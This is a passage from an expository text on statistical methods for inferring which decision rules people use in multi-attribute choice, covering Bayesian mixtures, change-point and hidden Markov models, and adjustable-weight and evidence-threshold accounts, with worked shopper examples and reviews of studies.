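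P(choice) = π₁ × P(choice | rule 1) + π₂ × P(choice | rule 2) + …

Here π₁ is the probability that the person uses rule 1, and the π values add up to 1. The shares of 26% and 74% for product A in the last section came from this formula with two rules. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a rule once the learner has seen the choice:

P(rule 1 | choice) = π₁ × P(choice | rule 1) ÷ P(choice)

The probability of a rule before seeing the choice is called the prior, and the probability afterwards is called the posterior. For an unhurried shopper who takes A, the posterior probability of the lexicographic rule is 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ 0.26, or 0.69.

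| | Prior for the lexicographic rule | Posterior if the shopper takes A | Posterior if the shopper takes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Hurried | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.31 |

So when an unhurried shopper takes A, there is still a 31% chance that they weighed everything and made a mistake, and when a hurried shopper takes B, there is the same chance that they chose on safety and made a mistake.

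If the shopper chooses between E and F instead, both rules favour E and give it a probability of 0.9. The two 0.9s cancel out, so the learner's posterior over the rules equals the prior. Such a trial would be slightly informative if people made more mistakes with one rule than with the other, but most of the information about the rule comes from conflict trials.

The learner usually has to estimate the priors too. If m is the probability of a mistake and π is the probability of the lexicographic rule, the share of conflict trials on which the shopper takes A is

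s = m + (1 − 2m) × π

With a share of 26%, a mistake rate of 10% gives π = 0.2, a rate of zero gives π = 0.26, and a rate of 26% gives π = 0, so the shopper may never have used the lexicographic rule. Choices between A and B alone can't show which mistake rate is right. The shopper takes F over E only by mistake, so the learner can estimate the mistake rate from choices between E and F. The learner therefore needs trials on which the rules agree to interpret those on which they disagree, even though it can't tell which rule was used when they agree.

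### One rule per person or one rule per trial

Suppose a shopper makes ten choices between A and B and takes each product five times. If the shopper used one rule throughout, with a 10% chance of a mistake on each choice, the probability of this sequence is 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵, or about 6 in a million. If the shopper picked one of the two rules at random for each choice, the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000.

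A shopper who uses one rule and makes mistakes half the time would produce this sequence with exactly the same probability, 0.5¹⁰, as one who switches between rules. A model with one rule per person and a free error rate, such as Olschewski and Rieskamp's, can therefore attribute all the switching to error.

Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2013), in *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models*, let the rule vary from trial to trial, with each rule having a fixed probability of being used. They compared this mixture with a single rule using a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the observed choices are under one model than under the other. The probability under each model is averaged over all possible values of its unknown parameters. A model that could fit almost any set of choices gives each set a low average probability, so greater flexibility alone doesn't favor the mixture.

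To test the method, the researchers simulated people who made 80 choices between pairs of options, using one rule, the other, or a mix. Knowing which option in a pair was better under one rule did not help predict which was better under the other. The researchers also varied how often the simulated people chose at random. When they chose at random on half the trials, a quarter of their choices were mistakes, since a random choice between two options is right half the time.

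| Simulated person | Better model | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, no random choices | Single rule | 40 |
| One rule on 80% of trials, no random choices | Mixture | 19 |
| Each rule on half the trials, no random choices | Mixture | Over 1,000,000 |
| One rule, half the trials random | Single rule | 4 |
| Each rule on half the trials, half the trials random | Mixture | 8 |
| The same, with 160 choices instead of 80 | Mixture | 84 |

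When people make no errors in applying the rules, the method detects switching even if it happens on a minority of trials. With a lot of error, it needs many more choices, and when people chose at random it could not distinguish the models. Detecting switching is also easier than ruling it out. A few choices can contradict a single rule, but a mixture of rules can always produce the same choices as a single rule, so 80 choices that all fit one rule gave a Bayes factor of only 40 in favor of that rule.

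Scheibehenne and colleagues then reanalysed Rieskamp and Otto's data, in which feedback had rewarded either take-the-best or the weighted additive rule. They used the last 48 choices, by which time people had mostly stopped changing. For 14 of the 20 people rewarded for the weighted additive rule, that rule alone fitted better than a mixture. For 16 of the 20 rewarded for take-the-best, the mixture fitted better. So most people in the take-the-best group seem to have gone on weighing some of the time, although the feedback kept rewarding a priority rule.

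The comparison is less decisive for some people than these counts suggest, because the counts include anyone whose Bayes factor was above 1, however slightly. The rule was also harder to identify than in the simulation, because the experiment wasn't designed to make the two rules' answers unrelated. A mixture may beat each of its rules and still lose to another model. In Newell and Lee (2011), *The right tool for the job*, a mixture lost to a model of gradual evidence accumulation.

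### Using other people's choices

A learner often has only a few conflict trials per person. Hierarchical models estimate the individuals and the group together, so that what the learner knows about the group helps make up for the lack of data on each person.

Suppose 90% of shoppers use the lexicographic rule on a fifth of their choices, and the other 10% use it on four fifths. A new shopper chooses A, the option that rule favors, on four of five conflict trials. With a 10% mistake rate, the estimate from those five choices alone is that the shopper uses the lexicographic rule 87.5% of the time. A hierarchical estimate also takes the group sizes into account. It gives a 72% chance that the shopper belongs to the smaller group, and so an expected share of lexicographic choices of 63%. If the two groups were equally common, the expected share would be 78%.

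Pulling estimates towards the group makes them more accurate on average, because an extreme result from five choices is often luck. But it makes them less accurate for people who really are unusual, and the pull is stronger for people who have made fewer choices. If someone always decides on safety in a population that rarely does, the estimate of how often they do so will be too low.

### Switches that come in runs

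A queue or tiredness lasts for several purchases, so the rule used on one trial may help predict the rule used on the next. So far, we have assumed that it does not.

Suppose a shopper makes 20 choices between A and B. In the first ten, they take B nine times and A once, and in the last ten they take A nine times and B once. Under independent mixing, the order doesn't matter. The estimated share of the lexicographic rule is one half, and the single A among the first ten has a 0.9 posterior probability of coming from that rule. A change-point model instead assumes the person used one rule up to some trial and another afterwards. With the switch after the tenth choice, the model treats the early A as a mistake.

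The 20 choices are about 150 times more probable under the change-point model, with one switch, than under independent mixing. This calculation takes the 10% mistake rate as known and treats every switch point and both directions of switching as equally likely beforehand. For independent mixing, it treats every possible share of the lexicographic rule as equally likely.

The learner must also allow for the possibility that the shopper never switched. A spike-and-slab prior puts some probability on no switch (the spike) and spreads the rest over the possible switches (the slab). Suppose the shopper takes B ten times and then A twice. The probability of a switch is now 90% if the spike started with half the probability, but only 50% if it started with 90%. Two surprising choices are weak evidence, so the estimate depends heavily on how common the learner thought switching was.

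Lee, Gluck and Walsh developed a Bayesian method of this kind in 2019. According to *Strategy Inference and Switch Detection Method Generalizes to Category Learning*, by Hough, Gluck and Lee, it corrects two common faults in earlier work by allowing participants to switch rules and by using other behaviour as well as choices.

The shopper example shows how response time can help identify the rule. Suppose an unhurried shopper takes less than fifteen seconds on 80% of lexicographic choices but on only 20% of weighed ones. If they take A quickly, the probability of the lexicographic rule rises from 0.69 to 0.90. If they take E over F quickly, it rises from 0.2 to 0.5, although the choice alone carried no information. But this works only while the shopper is free to take their time. With a fifteen-second limit, every choice is quick, whatever the rule. A learner who still treated speed as a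 sign of the lexicographic rule would infer priority rules under every deadline, whether or not the shopper used them.

*Modeling Strategy Switches in Multi-attribute Decision Making* (Lee and Gluck, 2021) extended the method to estimate how prone each person and the whole group are to switching, and the probability of moving from each rule to each other rule. Lee and Gluck applied the model to data from five earlier experiments with different designs and different sets of candidate rules.

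The direction of switches helps a preference learner infer why people switch. If people mostly move from weighing to a priority rule and stay there, fatigue or learning is a plausible cause. If they go back and forth as queues come and go, the queues are a better explanation. A model that picks a rule independently on each trial could give the same overall share of priority choices in both cases.

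Hidden Markov models describe this switching back and forth. The person is in one of several states, which the learner cannot observe, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose a shopper who has just weighed everything has a 5% chance of using the lexicographic rule next, while a shopper who has just used the lexicographic rule has an 80% chance of using it again. In the long run, the lexicographic rule accounts for 20% of choices, the same as for the unhurried shopper. But the posterior probability of the lexicographic rule after a choice of A depends on the rule used on the previous trial. It is 0.32 if the shopper was weighing and 0.97 if they were using the lexicographic rule.

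Neighboring trials can also help identify the rule used when both rules predict the same choice. If we are certain that the shopper used the lexicographic rule just before and just after choosing E, the probability that they also used it to choose E is above 98%.

Recent examples of these models separate attention from inattention, which is not the same as separating trade-off rules from priority rules. Bian, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments*, studied people with major depression and healthy controls. In 200 trials, participants judged whether a cartoon face had a short or a long mouth. Correct answers for the short mouth earned rewards more often, so people could learn to favour that answer. In the "engaged" state of the model, people choose according to the rewards they have learned to expect, and in the "lapsed" state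 they guess. The probability of being engaged on the next trial follows

logit P(engaged next | current state) = γ₀ + γ₁ × X

where logit is the logarithm of the odds, X contains characteristics of the person, and γ₀ and γ₁ differ between the two states. The patients were engaged less often than the controls and took longer to decide when they were.

A lapsed state describes random choices, so it would not pick up someone who systematically followed a priority rule, such as always choosing on safety. X also describes the person and doesn't change from trial to trial, so estimating the effect of queues would require a variable that changes when the queue does.

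Bian, Wang and Guo (2026), in *Shared Hidden-factor Information Framework for Multiple Behavioral Tasks*, fitted the face task together with a second task, in which people reported the direction of an arrow surrounded by distracting arrows. People who were slow in one task tended to be slow in the other, with a correlation of 0.57 among patients and 0.76 among controls. In simulations, estimating both tasks together was more accurate than estimating them separately. In the model, the tasks share factors for how cautious people are and which answer they lean towards, but each task has its own probabilities of switching between states. The study therefore doesn't show that people who switch often in one task also do so in another.

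Model fits, as well as runs, can suggest switching. Hu, Shen and Dai (2023) report in *Strategy Switching in Sequential Decision Tasks* that a model with switching fitted about half of 617 people better than any of three single-strategy models. These people played the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which people learn from wins and losses which decks are best. In their own experiment, Hu, Shen and Dai found that the switching model fitted a larger proportion of people best in a 200-trial game than in a 100-trial game. They take this as evidence that people switch more in longer games, but longer games also provide more data with which to detect switching.

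### Letting conditions set the probabilities

A learner who knows when the shopper was in a hurry can include this in the model by making the probability of each rule depend on the conditions:

logit π = a + b × hurry

where hurry is 1 for a hurried choice and 0 otherwise. For the shopper, whose π is 0.2 without a hurry and 0.8 with one, a is −1.39 and b is 2.77. The model can then attribute the extra choices of A to the queue and leave the safety weight alone. It needs choices from both conditions to do this, and enough conflict trials in each.

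Scheibehenne and colleagues tested an extreme version, in which the conditions determine the rule, on data from an experiment where people used wind speed to predict how fast a fire would spread. Fires spread fastest when the wind was very weak or very strong. For one group, the colour of the display usually showed which half of this U-shaped curve applied, so they could learn one simple rule per colour. Only eight of the 24 people clearly did, while many of the others seem to have learned the whole curve and ignored the colour. People don't always use a rule that the conditions make convenient, so a learner should estimate how strongly each person responds to conditions.

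In the orange juice survey, Swait and Adamowicz used a measure of how difficult each choice was instead of a simple yes or no. They took entropy from information theory:

H = −Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of choosing option i. H is 0 when one option is certain to be chosen, 0.69 for two equally attractive options and 1.39 for four. To get the probabilities, they used a rough model that gives every attribute the same weight. They measured accumulated effort by adding up the entropy of all the earlier choices in the survey.

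Both measures go into a score, with squared terms so that their effects can level off or reverse. Two cutoffs on this score divide people into three states, each with its own set of weights. Swait and Adamowicz compared models with one to four states using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better, and the criterion was lowest with three states, at 7,290, compared with 7,473 for one, 7,385 for two and 7,302 for four.

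Between the state that uses nearly all the attributes and the one dominated by brand and sweetness is a third, in which people seem to use only some facts about some brands. The published estimates imply the following probabilities. (The equations in the paper order the states the opposite way from its figures and discussion, which the table follows.)

| Choice | Nearly all attributes | Some facts about some brands | Mainly brand and sweetness |
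|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, entropy 0.57 | 73% | 12% | 15% |
| First choice, entropy 1 | 61% | 15% | 24% |
| First choice, four equally attractive options | 26% | 16% | 58% |
| Halfway through the survey, entropy 1 | 45% | 17% | 37% |
| Last choice, entropy 1 | 63% | 14% | 22% |

The difficulty of the current choice matters more than its position in the survey. Swait and Adamowicz interpret the change over the first half as fatigue, but the estimates imply that it reverses in the second half, and that by the last choice people are about as likely to use nearly all the attributes as at the start. This reversal is hard to explain as steadily growing fatigue. People may have become better at the task, or a squared term may be too crude to describe what happened.

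Entropy also measures only one kind of difficulty. With equal weights, product B beats A easily, so the choice counts as easier than one between two products with the same sum of ratings. But choosing between A and B is a conflict trial, in which the shopper has to decide how much safety to give up. Entropy may miss choices that people find hard for this reason.

*The Influence of Task Complexity on Consumer Choice* (Swait and Adamowicz, 2001), the published version of the study, describes the model as working "within a maintained compensatory framework". All three states are weighted additive rules with different weights, so the model has no state for a true lexicographic rule and can only approximate one with a very large weight. The estimates suggest that people's weights shift with difficulty, which could reflect either a change of rule or a change of emphasis within the same rule.

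*Complexity effects in choice experiments-based models* introduces a complexity-adjusted mixed logit model. A mixed logit lets the weights differ from person to person, so lasting differences in taste are less likely to look like changes of rule than in Swait and Adamowicz's model. The adjustment lets behaviour depend on the difficulty of the choice, defined by the number of options, the number of attributes and how close the best options are in value. The model also includes how long each person took. The paper uses the model to predict market shares at different levels of complexity.

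### Where the estimates break down

Many data sets, including Pachur's Berlin experiment and perhaps most records of everyday purchases, contain too few conflict trials to estimate the share of the lexicographic rule precisely. If its true share is 20% and the mistake rate is known to be 10%, ten conflict trials give a 95% interval for the share from 0 to about 54%, and a hundred give 9% to 31%. If the mistake rate is 25%, the interval from a hundred trials widens to between 1% and 39%.

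If the shopper picks a rule afresh on each trial, repeating the same conflict trial between A and B a thousand times gives the learner only one number, the share of choices that were A. Many combinations of rules and mistakes could produce that share. To tell them apart, the learner needs different pairs, trials in which the shopper keeps the same rule for several choices in a row, or other evidence such as response times.

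In preferential choice, the learner may not know which trials are conflict trials, because that depends on the person's weights. A and B are a conflict for the shopper, who gives safety half the weight. For someone whose safety weight is above five sixths, both rules favour A, so the learner can't tell from a choice of A which rule they used. A learner who assumed the shopper's weights would still conclude that this person almost always used the lexicographic rule. Inference tasks mostly avoid this problem, but in preferential choice the learner has to infer the values and the rules together, which is harder.

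Researchers can, in principle, use a person's choices to infer which rule that person follows. *Classifying strategy use in multi-attribute subjective choice* presents a Bayesian model that infers each individual's rule in conjoint experiments in political science, where people choose between options described by several attributes. Most earlier research on such experiments estimated only how important each attribute was to the group as a whole.

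Leaving out a rule that people use can cause larger errors than having too little data. Suppose a shopper always tallies, choosing the product that is better on more attributes, but makes a mistake 10% of the time. The learner considers only the lexicographic and weighted additive rules. Product G scores 9 on safety and 4 on both comfort and price, and product H scores 5 on everything. Both of the learner's rules favour G, but the shopper takes H 90% of the time. Between A and B, the shopper takes B 90% of the time, which is consistent with the weighted additive rule.

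With equal numbers of both pairs, the best fit has a mistake rate of 50%. The learner concludes that the shopper is guessing, although tallying would predict nine out of ten choices correctly. A Bayes factor would not reveal the problem, because it only compares the learner's models with each other and does not measure whether any of them is good. Scheibehenne and colleagues therefore also recommend generating new choices from the fitted model and checking how often they match the real ones. Here they would match only half the time.

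Adding more rules is not a complete solution, because with enough rules on the list, one will fit any person by luck. Scheibehenne and colleagues call this danger "strategy sprawl". Some rules are also hard to distinguish from errors. The researchers reanalysed a study in which 805 children and teenagers predicted which way a balance scale would tip. One candidate rule considers both the weights and their distances but does not specify how to combine them, so it predicted random guesses on 15 of the 25 problems. A child who used it therefore looked much like a child who used another rule carelessly.

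How a model treats errors can also change the result. Heck (2017) compared versions of each rule in which people make mistakes at a constant rate with versions in which the rate depends on the problem. The 104 participants made 40 choices on each type of problem. In simulations, the method recovered each rule more than 90% of the time. Two statistical criteria led to different conclusions about the errors.

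| Best description | Normalised maximum likelihood | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive, constant errors | 46% | 32% |
| Weighted additive, varying errors | 32% | 46% |
| Take-the-best, constant errors | 7% | 6% |
| Take-the-best, varying errors | 2% | 3% |

With both criteria, 78% of people used a weighted additive rule and 9% used take-the-best. The estimated rule was therefore much more reliable than the estimated pattern of errors, at least when people had many well-chosen problems. Atun and colleagues also checked how well their method recovers rules from simulated choices. But a recovery rate above 90% applies only to simulated people who use one of the listed rules, and it is little evidence of how well the method would identify a rule that changes from trial to trial.

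Weak identification between states is the least visible of these problems, because the software still returns a number for every parameter. In Swait and Adamowicz's middle state, 11 of the 20 estimated weights have t-statistics between −0.1 and 0.1. A t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually want it to be about 2 or more in either direction. The weight on the sweetness of one brand, Old South, is −11.0 with a t-statistic of 0.0, so its standard error must be above 200 and the data are compatible with almost any value for the weight.

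Swait and Adamowicz interpret such weights as information that people did not use. But the estimate for sweetness is large and extremely uncertain, probably because the model assigned too few informative choices to this state. A weight near zero with a small standard error would be evidence that people ignored sweetness. The description of the middle state as a simplified rule therefore rests on a few well-estimated weights, mostly for the generic brand, and on the absence of evidence about the rest. Swait and Adamowicz also estimated the probability of each state separately for every choice and did not model how individuals moved between states, so, as they acknowledge, their results only suggest the order in which people simplified.

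Bian and colleagues (2025) report that choices alone often don't contain enough information to estimate models that switch between states, so they added response times. A learner with only a purchase history has no response times, and usually no record of the queue either.

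## Several rules or one adjustable rule

The methods in the last section look for the rule behind each choice, which makes sense only if people have several rules to choose from. According to the adjustable-weight account, people always use one rule, which is to weigh the attributes and add up the results. The weights become more or less unequal as conditions change, and very unequal weights lead to the same choices as a priority rule. On this account, a hurried shopper who takes product A is using the same rule as before but temporarily giving safety more weight.

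### Raising weights to a power

In the simplest version, the person raises each weight to some power and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table shows the results for the shopper's weights.

| Power | Safety | Comfort | Price | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
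| 4 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 6.4 | 6.2 |

Above a power of about 3.6, the shopper takes A.

In inference tasks, the starting weights are the validities of the cues, meaning how often each cue points to the right option when it distinguishes between the two. If every cue is simply good or bad, raising the weights to a power of 0 gives tallying, a power of 1 gives the weighted additive rule, and a large power gives take-the-best. The match with take-the-best is exact once each weight is larger than the sum of all the smaller weights, because the less important cues can then never outweigh a more important one. For four cues with validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, this happens at a power of about 4.9. Above that power, someone who weighs every cue and someone who stops at the first cue that distinguishes between the options make identical choices.

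With graded ratings, the match is only approximate. At a power of 4, the shopper slightly prefers A to B, but would take B if its comfort rating rose from 8 to 10. Someone using the lexicographic rule would still choose A however comfortable B became.

The account also needs a reason for the weights to change. Wichary and Smolen (2016), in *Neural Underpinnings of Decision Strategy Selection*, suggest that stress, pain or mental load can do it. They use a different formula with a similar effect, in which each weight is proportional to

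e^(β × validity)

where β, the gain, is how strongly the brain amplifies important signals. In their example, a person compares two diamonds on six cues with validities from 0.706 down to 0.6. One diamond is good on the first and last cues, the other on the second, fourth and last. With a gain of 5, the top cue has 21% of the weight and the second diamond wins by 0.47 to 0.34. With a gain of 35, the top cue has half the weight and the first diamond wins by 0.51 to 0.34.

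Wichary and Smolen offer this as a hypothesis. It fits an earlier experiment of theirs, in which emotionally aroused people looked up less information and paid more attention to the most important cue. But in the model, a higher gain also makes choices more consistent. In the example, the probability of choosing the diamond with the higher total rises from 67% to over 99%. In Olschewski and Rieskamp's experiments, time pressure made people less consistent, so a higher gain can't be the only effect of a deadline.

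### A comparison run by an automated system

The power model recently beat a mixture of two rules in a direct comparison. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that uses large language models to do much of a research team's work. AutoCog keeps two rival theories, each written as a program that can simulate choices. It designs experiments for which the theories predict different results, runs them online with paid participants, and rewrites or replaces the theory that does worse.

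In each experiment, 25 people judged which of two made-up products was better, based on ratings of 0 or 1 from several experts. The screen showed each expert's validity as a percentage. People had no time limit and did not learn whether their answers were right until the end. After ten experiments with 250 people, two models remained in AutoCog, the power model and a mixture model in which a person uses take-the-best on some trials and a weighted rule on others.

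For each pair of products, Jagadish and colleagues compared the share of people who chose the second product with the share each model predicted. The mean squared error was 0.0097 for the power model and 0.0482 for the mixture, so their predictions were typically off by about 10 and 22 percentage points, respectively.

This result is weaker evidence against switching than it looks. The weighted rule inside the mixture also raises the validities to a power, so a mixture in which nobody uses take-the-best is nearly the same as the power model. If the researchers had fitted both models to the choices, the mixture could hardly have done much worse. But AutoCog doesn't fit its models. It simulates people with parameters drawn at random from ranges written into each theory, and the mixture may have lost because its ranges produced too many people using take-the-best. AutoCog also wrote both models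 itself, so the mixture may not be the best one a supporter of switching could build, and the power model may not be the best adjustable rule.

The measure also doesn't show what individuals do. The share choosing each product on a conflict trial would be about 50% if half the participants always used take-the-best and the other half always weighed, if everyone switched at random, or if everyone had a middling power and was nearly indifferent. The experiments did not include the conditions that are supposed to make people switch, since nobody was in a hurry and the validities were on the screen.

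The power model did predict data that AutoCog had not used, from a published study by Hilbig and Moshagen with 24 pairs and validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Its error was 0.038, compared with 0.054 for the weighted additive rule and 0.076 for take-the-best. Jagadish and colleagues did not report the mixture's error on this study, so the result supports unequal weights over each simple rule but is not evidence for or against switching. They also note that two earlier projects, one of them using language models, had independently arrived at a similar model.

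In a second run, the experts' ratings could take several values, as the shopper's do. AutoCog dropped both take-the-best and tallying within two cycles. In the theory the researchers picked from this run, people add up weighted ratings, but a step from 0 to 1 counts for more than a step from 4 to 5. The researchers then registered their predictions and tested 50 new people on trials designed to separate this model from others. Where it disagreed with take-the-best, people's choices matched it on about 63% of trials. So most of these choices fit a trade-off rule, though a sizeable minority fit a priority rule.

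### Stopping when there is enough evidence

Another way to unite the rules is to vary how much evidence people need before they decide. Lee and Cummins proposed in *Evidence accumulation in decision making* (2004) that people look at cues in order of validity, keep a running total of the evidence, and decide as soon as one option's lead reaches a threshold. With a very low threshold, people follow take-the-best, and with a very high one, they use every cue.

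Suppose the best of four cues favours option A and the other three favour option B. The evidence from a cue with validity v is ln(v ÷ (1 − v)), counted as positive if the cue favours A and negative if it favours B.

| Cue | Validity | Evidence | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | +2.20 | 2.20 |
| Second | 0.8 | −1.39 | 0.81 |
| Third | 0.7 | −0.85 | −0.04 |
| Fourth | 0.6 | −0.41 | −0.44 |

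A person with a threshold of 2 stops after the first cue and chooses A. With a threshold of 3, neither option gets far enough ahead for the person to stop early, so the person looks at all four cues and chooses B because the final total is negative.

Newell, Collins and Lee (2007), in *Adjusting the Spanner*, compare a single adjustable rule to a spanner whose jaws a person can open wider to take in more evidence. They trained 47 students to pick out members of a secret society by their clothes, using pairs on which take-the-best and the full weighted rule agreed. The students then judged five pairs on which the rules disagreed, several times each, with the clothes described in text in one block and shown as pictures in the other. Twelve students consistently followed take-the-best, eight consistently used all the evidence, and nine consistently used one rule for text and the other for pictures.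 The other 18 showed none of these patterns.

A threshold model that let people change groups between text and pictures explained 87% of the choices, compared with 70% for a model in which everyone stayed in the same group. It was still the better model after a penalty for its extra complexity. But a learning model could describe the nine students who changed groups as switching rules when the format changed. The format doesn't explain the change under either description, since five of them used take-the-best with text and four used it with pictures.

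The amount of information people gather is more revealing. Newell and Lee (2009), in *Learning to Adapt Evidence Thresholds in Decision Making*, had 59 students make 200 judgements about which of two samples contained more fuel, running up to nine tests on each pair. Take-the-best was as accurate as using all the tests in the first 50 and last 50 trials, but less accurate in the 100 between. Nobody told the students about these changes, but they ran more tests in the middle part and fewer at the end. In each experiment, 83% of them cut back in the last part, even though their accuracy gave them no reason to. The tests took time, and the students seem to have learned that they could skip some.

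A movable threshold explains this kind of adjustment naturally, because people can require slightly more or less evidence. Someone with only two rules would have to alternate between them to produce intermediate amounts of search.

*Toolbox or adjustable spanner?* (2016) tested the stopping point more directly. In three experiments, participants saw some of the information and could uncover the rest, and the researchers varied how strong the visible evidence was. If people follow a fixed rule, that rule determines when they stop, but if they have a threshold, they should stop once the evidence in view is strong enough. Most participants' behaviour fitted a threshold. This is good evidence for a threshold when people have to decide whether to keep looking. When all the information is open from the start, separate rules have sometimes predicted choices better than a movable threshold.

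The threshold model also won Newell and Lee's 2011 comparison, where the alternative was a mixture in which people use take-the-best or the full weighted rule with some probability on each decision. They call this mixture naive. It leaves out the main idea of the effort account, that the probability depends on the problem, so the result provides little evidence about people who switch rules for a reason.

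### Weighing everything at once

In Glöckner and Betsch's network, attributes and options are nodes, and activation spreads between them until the network settles into a stable state that fits the evidence as well as possible. The person chooses the option with the most activation. The network uses neither rules nor stopping points. Because all the attributes act at the same time, an extra attribute doesn't have to slow the decision. Atun and colleagues report that in a later experiment by Glöckner and Betsch, people decided faster with an additional attribute when it made the information more coherent.

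If weighing takes so little effort, people have less reason to switch to a priority rule. After reviewing their own experiments, Bröder and Newell (2008, *Challenging some common beliefs*) also questioned whether trade-off rules take more mental effort than priority rules. Pachur's diamond study suggests that weighing is easy only up to a point, since people who weighed took two to three times as long with eight attributes as with four.

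Response times can help distinguish weighing from a rule that imitates it, such as choosing on one random attribute each time. In Atun and colleagues' simulations, low accuracy identified the people who used this rule, but accuracy is not a reliable clue if they ignore small gaps between the options. When simulated people moved on to another attribute whenever the gap was below three points, they picked the better of two job candidates with three attributes 83% of the time, about as often as real participants.

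Such a person should still choose quickly when the gaps are large. The table shows two example pairs of candidates from Atun and colleagues, with attribute weights of 3, 2 and 1.

| | Wide gaps: candidate 1 | Wide gaps: candidate 2 | Narrow gaps: candidate 1 | Narrow gaps: candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attribute | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Second attribute | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Third attribute | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
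| Weighted average | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The weighted averages differ by a third of a point in both pairs, so someone who weighs all the attributes should find the pairs equally hard. Someone who looks at one attribute sees a gap of at least four points in the first pair, whichever attribute they use, and can answer quickly. In the second pair, they see a gap of two points or none. Across many trials, this person's response times should fall as the spread of the attribute differences grows. In the simulation, the correlation between spread and response time was −0.18.

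Atun and colleagues tested this with 54 people in Paris, who each made 450 choices between job candidates, 150 each with three, four and five attributes. People had three to five seconds for each choice. They were right 84% of the time and usually took about 1.5 seconds.

About two thirds of participants mostly followed the weighted additive rule on conflict trials. Some of these were too accurate to be looking at one attribute at a time. For the rest, the average correlation between response time and spread was 0.05, 0.01 and −0.02 with three, four and five attributes, so the predicted slowing on narrow gaps did not appear. Across all participants, response times fell as the difference between the weighted averages grew, which is convincing evidence that these people were combining attributes. A second experiment with 63 people in another country also found no sign of the predicted correlation,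 although only 51% of participants mostly followed the weighted additive rule with three attributes, and 40% with four.

Before fitting models to the real choices, Atun and colleagues simulated 50 sets of choices from each of four models and checked which model fitted best. Two of the models use one randomly selected attribute. One of these ignores gaps below a threshold, and the other lets the probability of selecting each attribute vary from person to person.

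| True model | Best fit: random attribute with threshold | Best fit: random attribute, own probabilities | Best fit: take-the-best | Best fit: weighted additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random attribute with threshold | 80% | 0% | 4% | 16% |
| Random attribute, own probabilities | 16% | 66% | 4% | 14% |
| Take-the-best | 0% | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| Weighted additive | 0% | 0% | 2% | 98% |

Choices alone almost always identify people who weigh every attribute. The label "weighted additive" is less reliable, because some people who choose on a single attribute also receive it. If equal numbers of people used each of the four models, only about 75% of those with this label would be correctly classified, which is why response times matter.

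Weighted choices made up 62% of choices on conflict trials with three attributes, 57% with four and 56% with five. Atun and colleagues interpret this as a shift away from weighing as choices become more complex. But the drop is small, and random errors may explain part of it, since accuracy also fell. Differences between people were larger and fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.59 between people's shares of weighted choices with three and with five attributes. For a preference learner, this suggests that some people tend to follow the top attribute, and that this tendency lasts at least one session and doesn't come from their own values.

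The people who mostly followed take-the-best were slower and less confident when the other attributes conflicted with the top one, even after the researchers controlled for the size of the gap on the top attribute. Take-the-best doesn't predict this, because someone using it would ignore the other attributes. The result supports the idea that these people considered all the attributes and gave the top one a very large weight.

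The same data are evidence against explaining everyone's choices with a movable threshold. On that account, people who follow take-the-best have low thresholds and should decide faster, but they were no faster than people who weighed the attributes. Choices that follow take-the-best on conflict trials should also be faster than other choices, because they need less evidence, but Atun and colleagues found this only in the first experiment, and only among people who mostly followed take-the-best. They suspect that these people may check attributes in sequence while others process them in parallel, in which case no single adjustable process would describe everyone.

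These results come from a task that makes weighing easy, with the numbers in a table and the weights shown. By contrast, when people had to learn from feedback which features made an insect poisonous, Bergert and Nosofsky found that most relied mainly on a single feature, and a model based on one randomly selected attribute described their choices well. Atun and colleagues point out that the rules always gave the same answer during training, so people who had found one useful feature had no reason to look for others. Shoppers rarely see their weights printed next to the ratings, and their situation may fall somewhere between the two experiments.

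### What separate rules explain better

Wichary and Smolen cite Newell's argument that behaviour may never show whether people have one adjustable process or several rules. This is often true when choices are the only evidence. In the earlier example with forty products, the shopper dropped everything rated below 7 on safety and then chose product D. A power of 2 would explain the same choice without a cutoff, since it gives D a total of 7.1, compared with 6.7 for C, 6.6 for B and 5.5 for A.

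The search record can show the difference. If the shopper never looked at B's comfort and price ratings, no weights on comfort and price could have affected B's elimination. Payne's flat hunters eliminated options this way. The power model doesn't predict the order in which people read the ratings. A threshold model predicts an order and a stopping point, but the versions described here are for choices between two options.

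The circular preferences that Tversky found are also a problem for a single rule with adjustable weights, because the weights would have to change from one pair of bets to the next, depending on how far apart the bets were. A supporter of adjustable weights could allow this, but the rule would then be equivalent to the lexicographic rule with a just-noticeable difference.

Verbal reports also support separate rules, though less clearly. The descriptions in Arrieta and Nielsen's experiments were more useful for complex choices, which would be surprising if only the balance of automatic weights had changed. But "I mostly went by administrative costs" describes a heavy weight and a priority rule equally well.

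The evidence so far suggests that adjustable weights describe choices between two options well when all the information is visible, and that separate rules better describe how people narrow down a long list. Most of this evidence comes from inference tasks, so how far it applies to people's own preferences is uncertain.

### What each account means for a preference learner

If people switch rules, the learner has to find the choices that came from a priority rule and estimate the weights from the others, because choices made on safety alone show little except that safety comes first. If people have one adjustable rule, every choice gives some information about all the weights, and the learner has to estimate how the power changes with the conditions.

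Suppose the hurried shopper's weights are 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02, and the learner knows that hurrying raises the power from 1 to 4. Taking the fourth root of each weight and rescaling gives back the unhurried weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the learner wrongly assumes the power is 3, the result is about 0.56, 0.28 and 0.16, which is still much closer to the unhurried weights than the hurried ones are.

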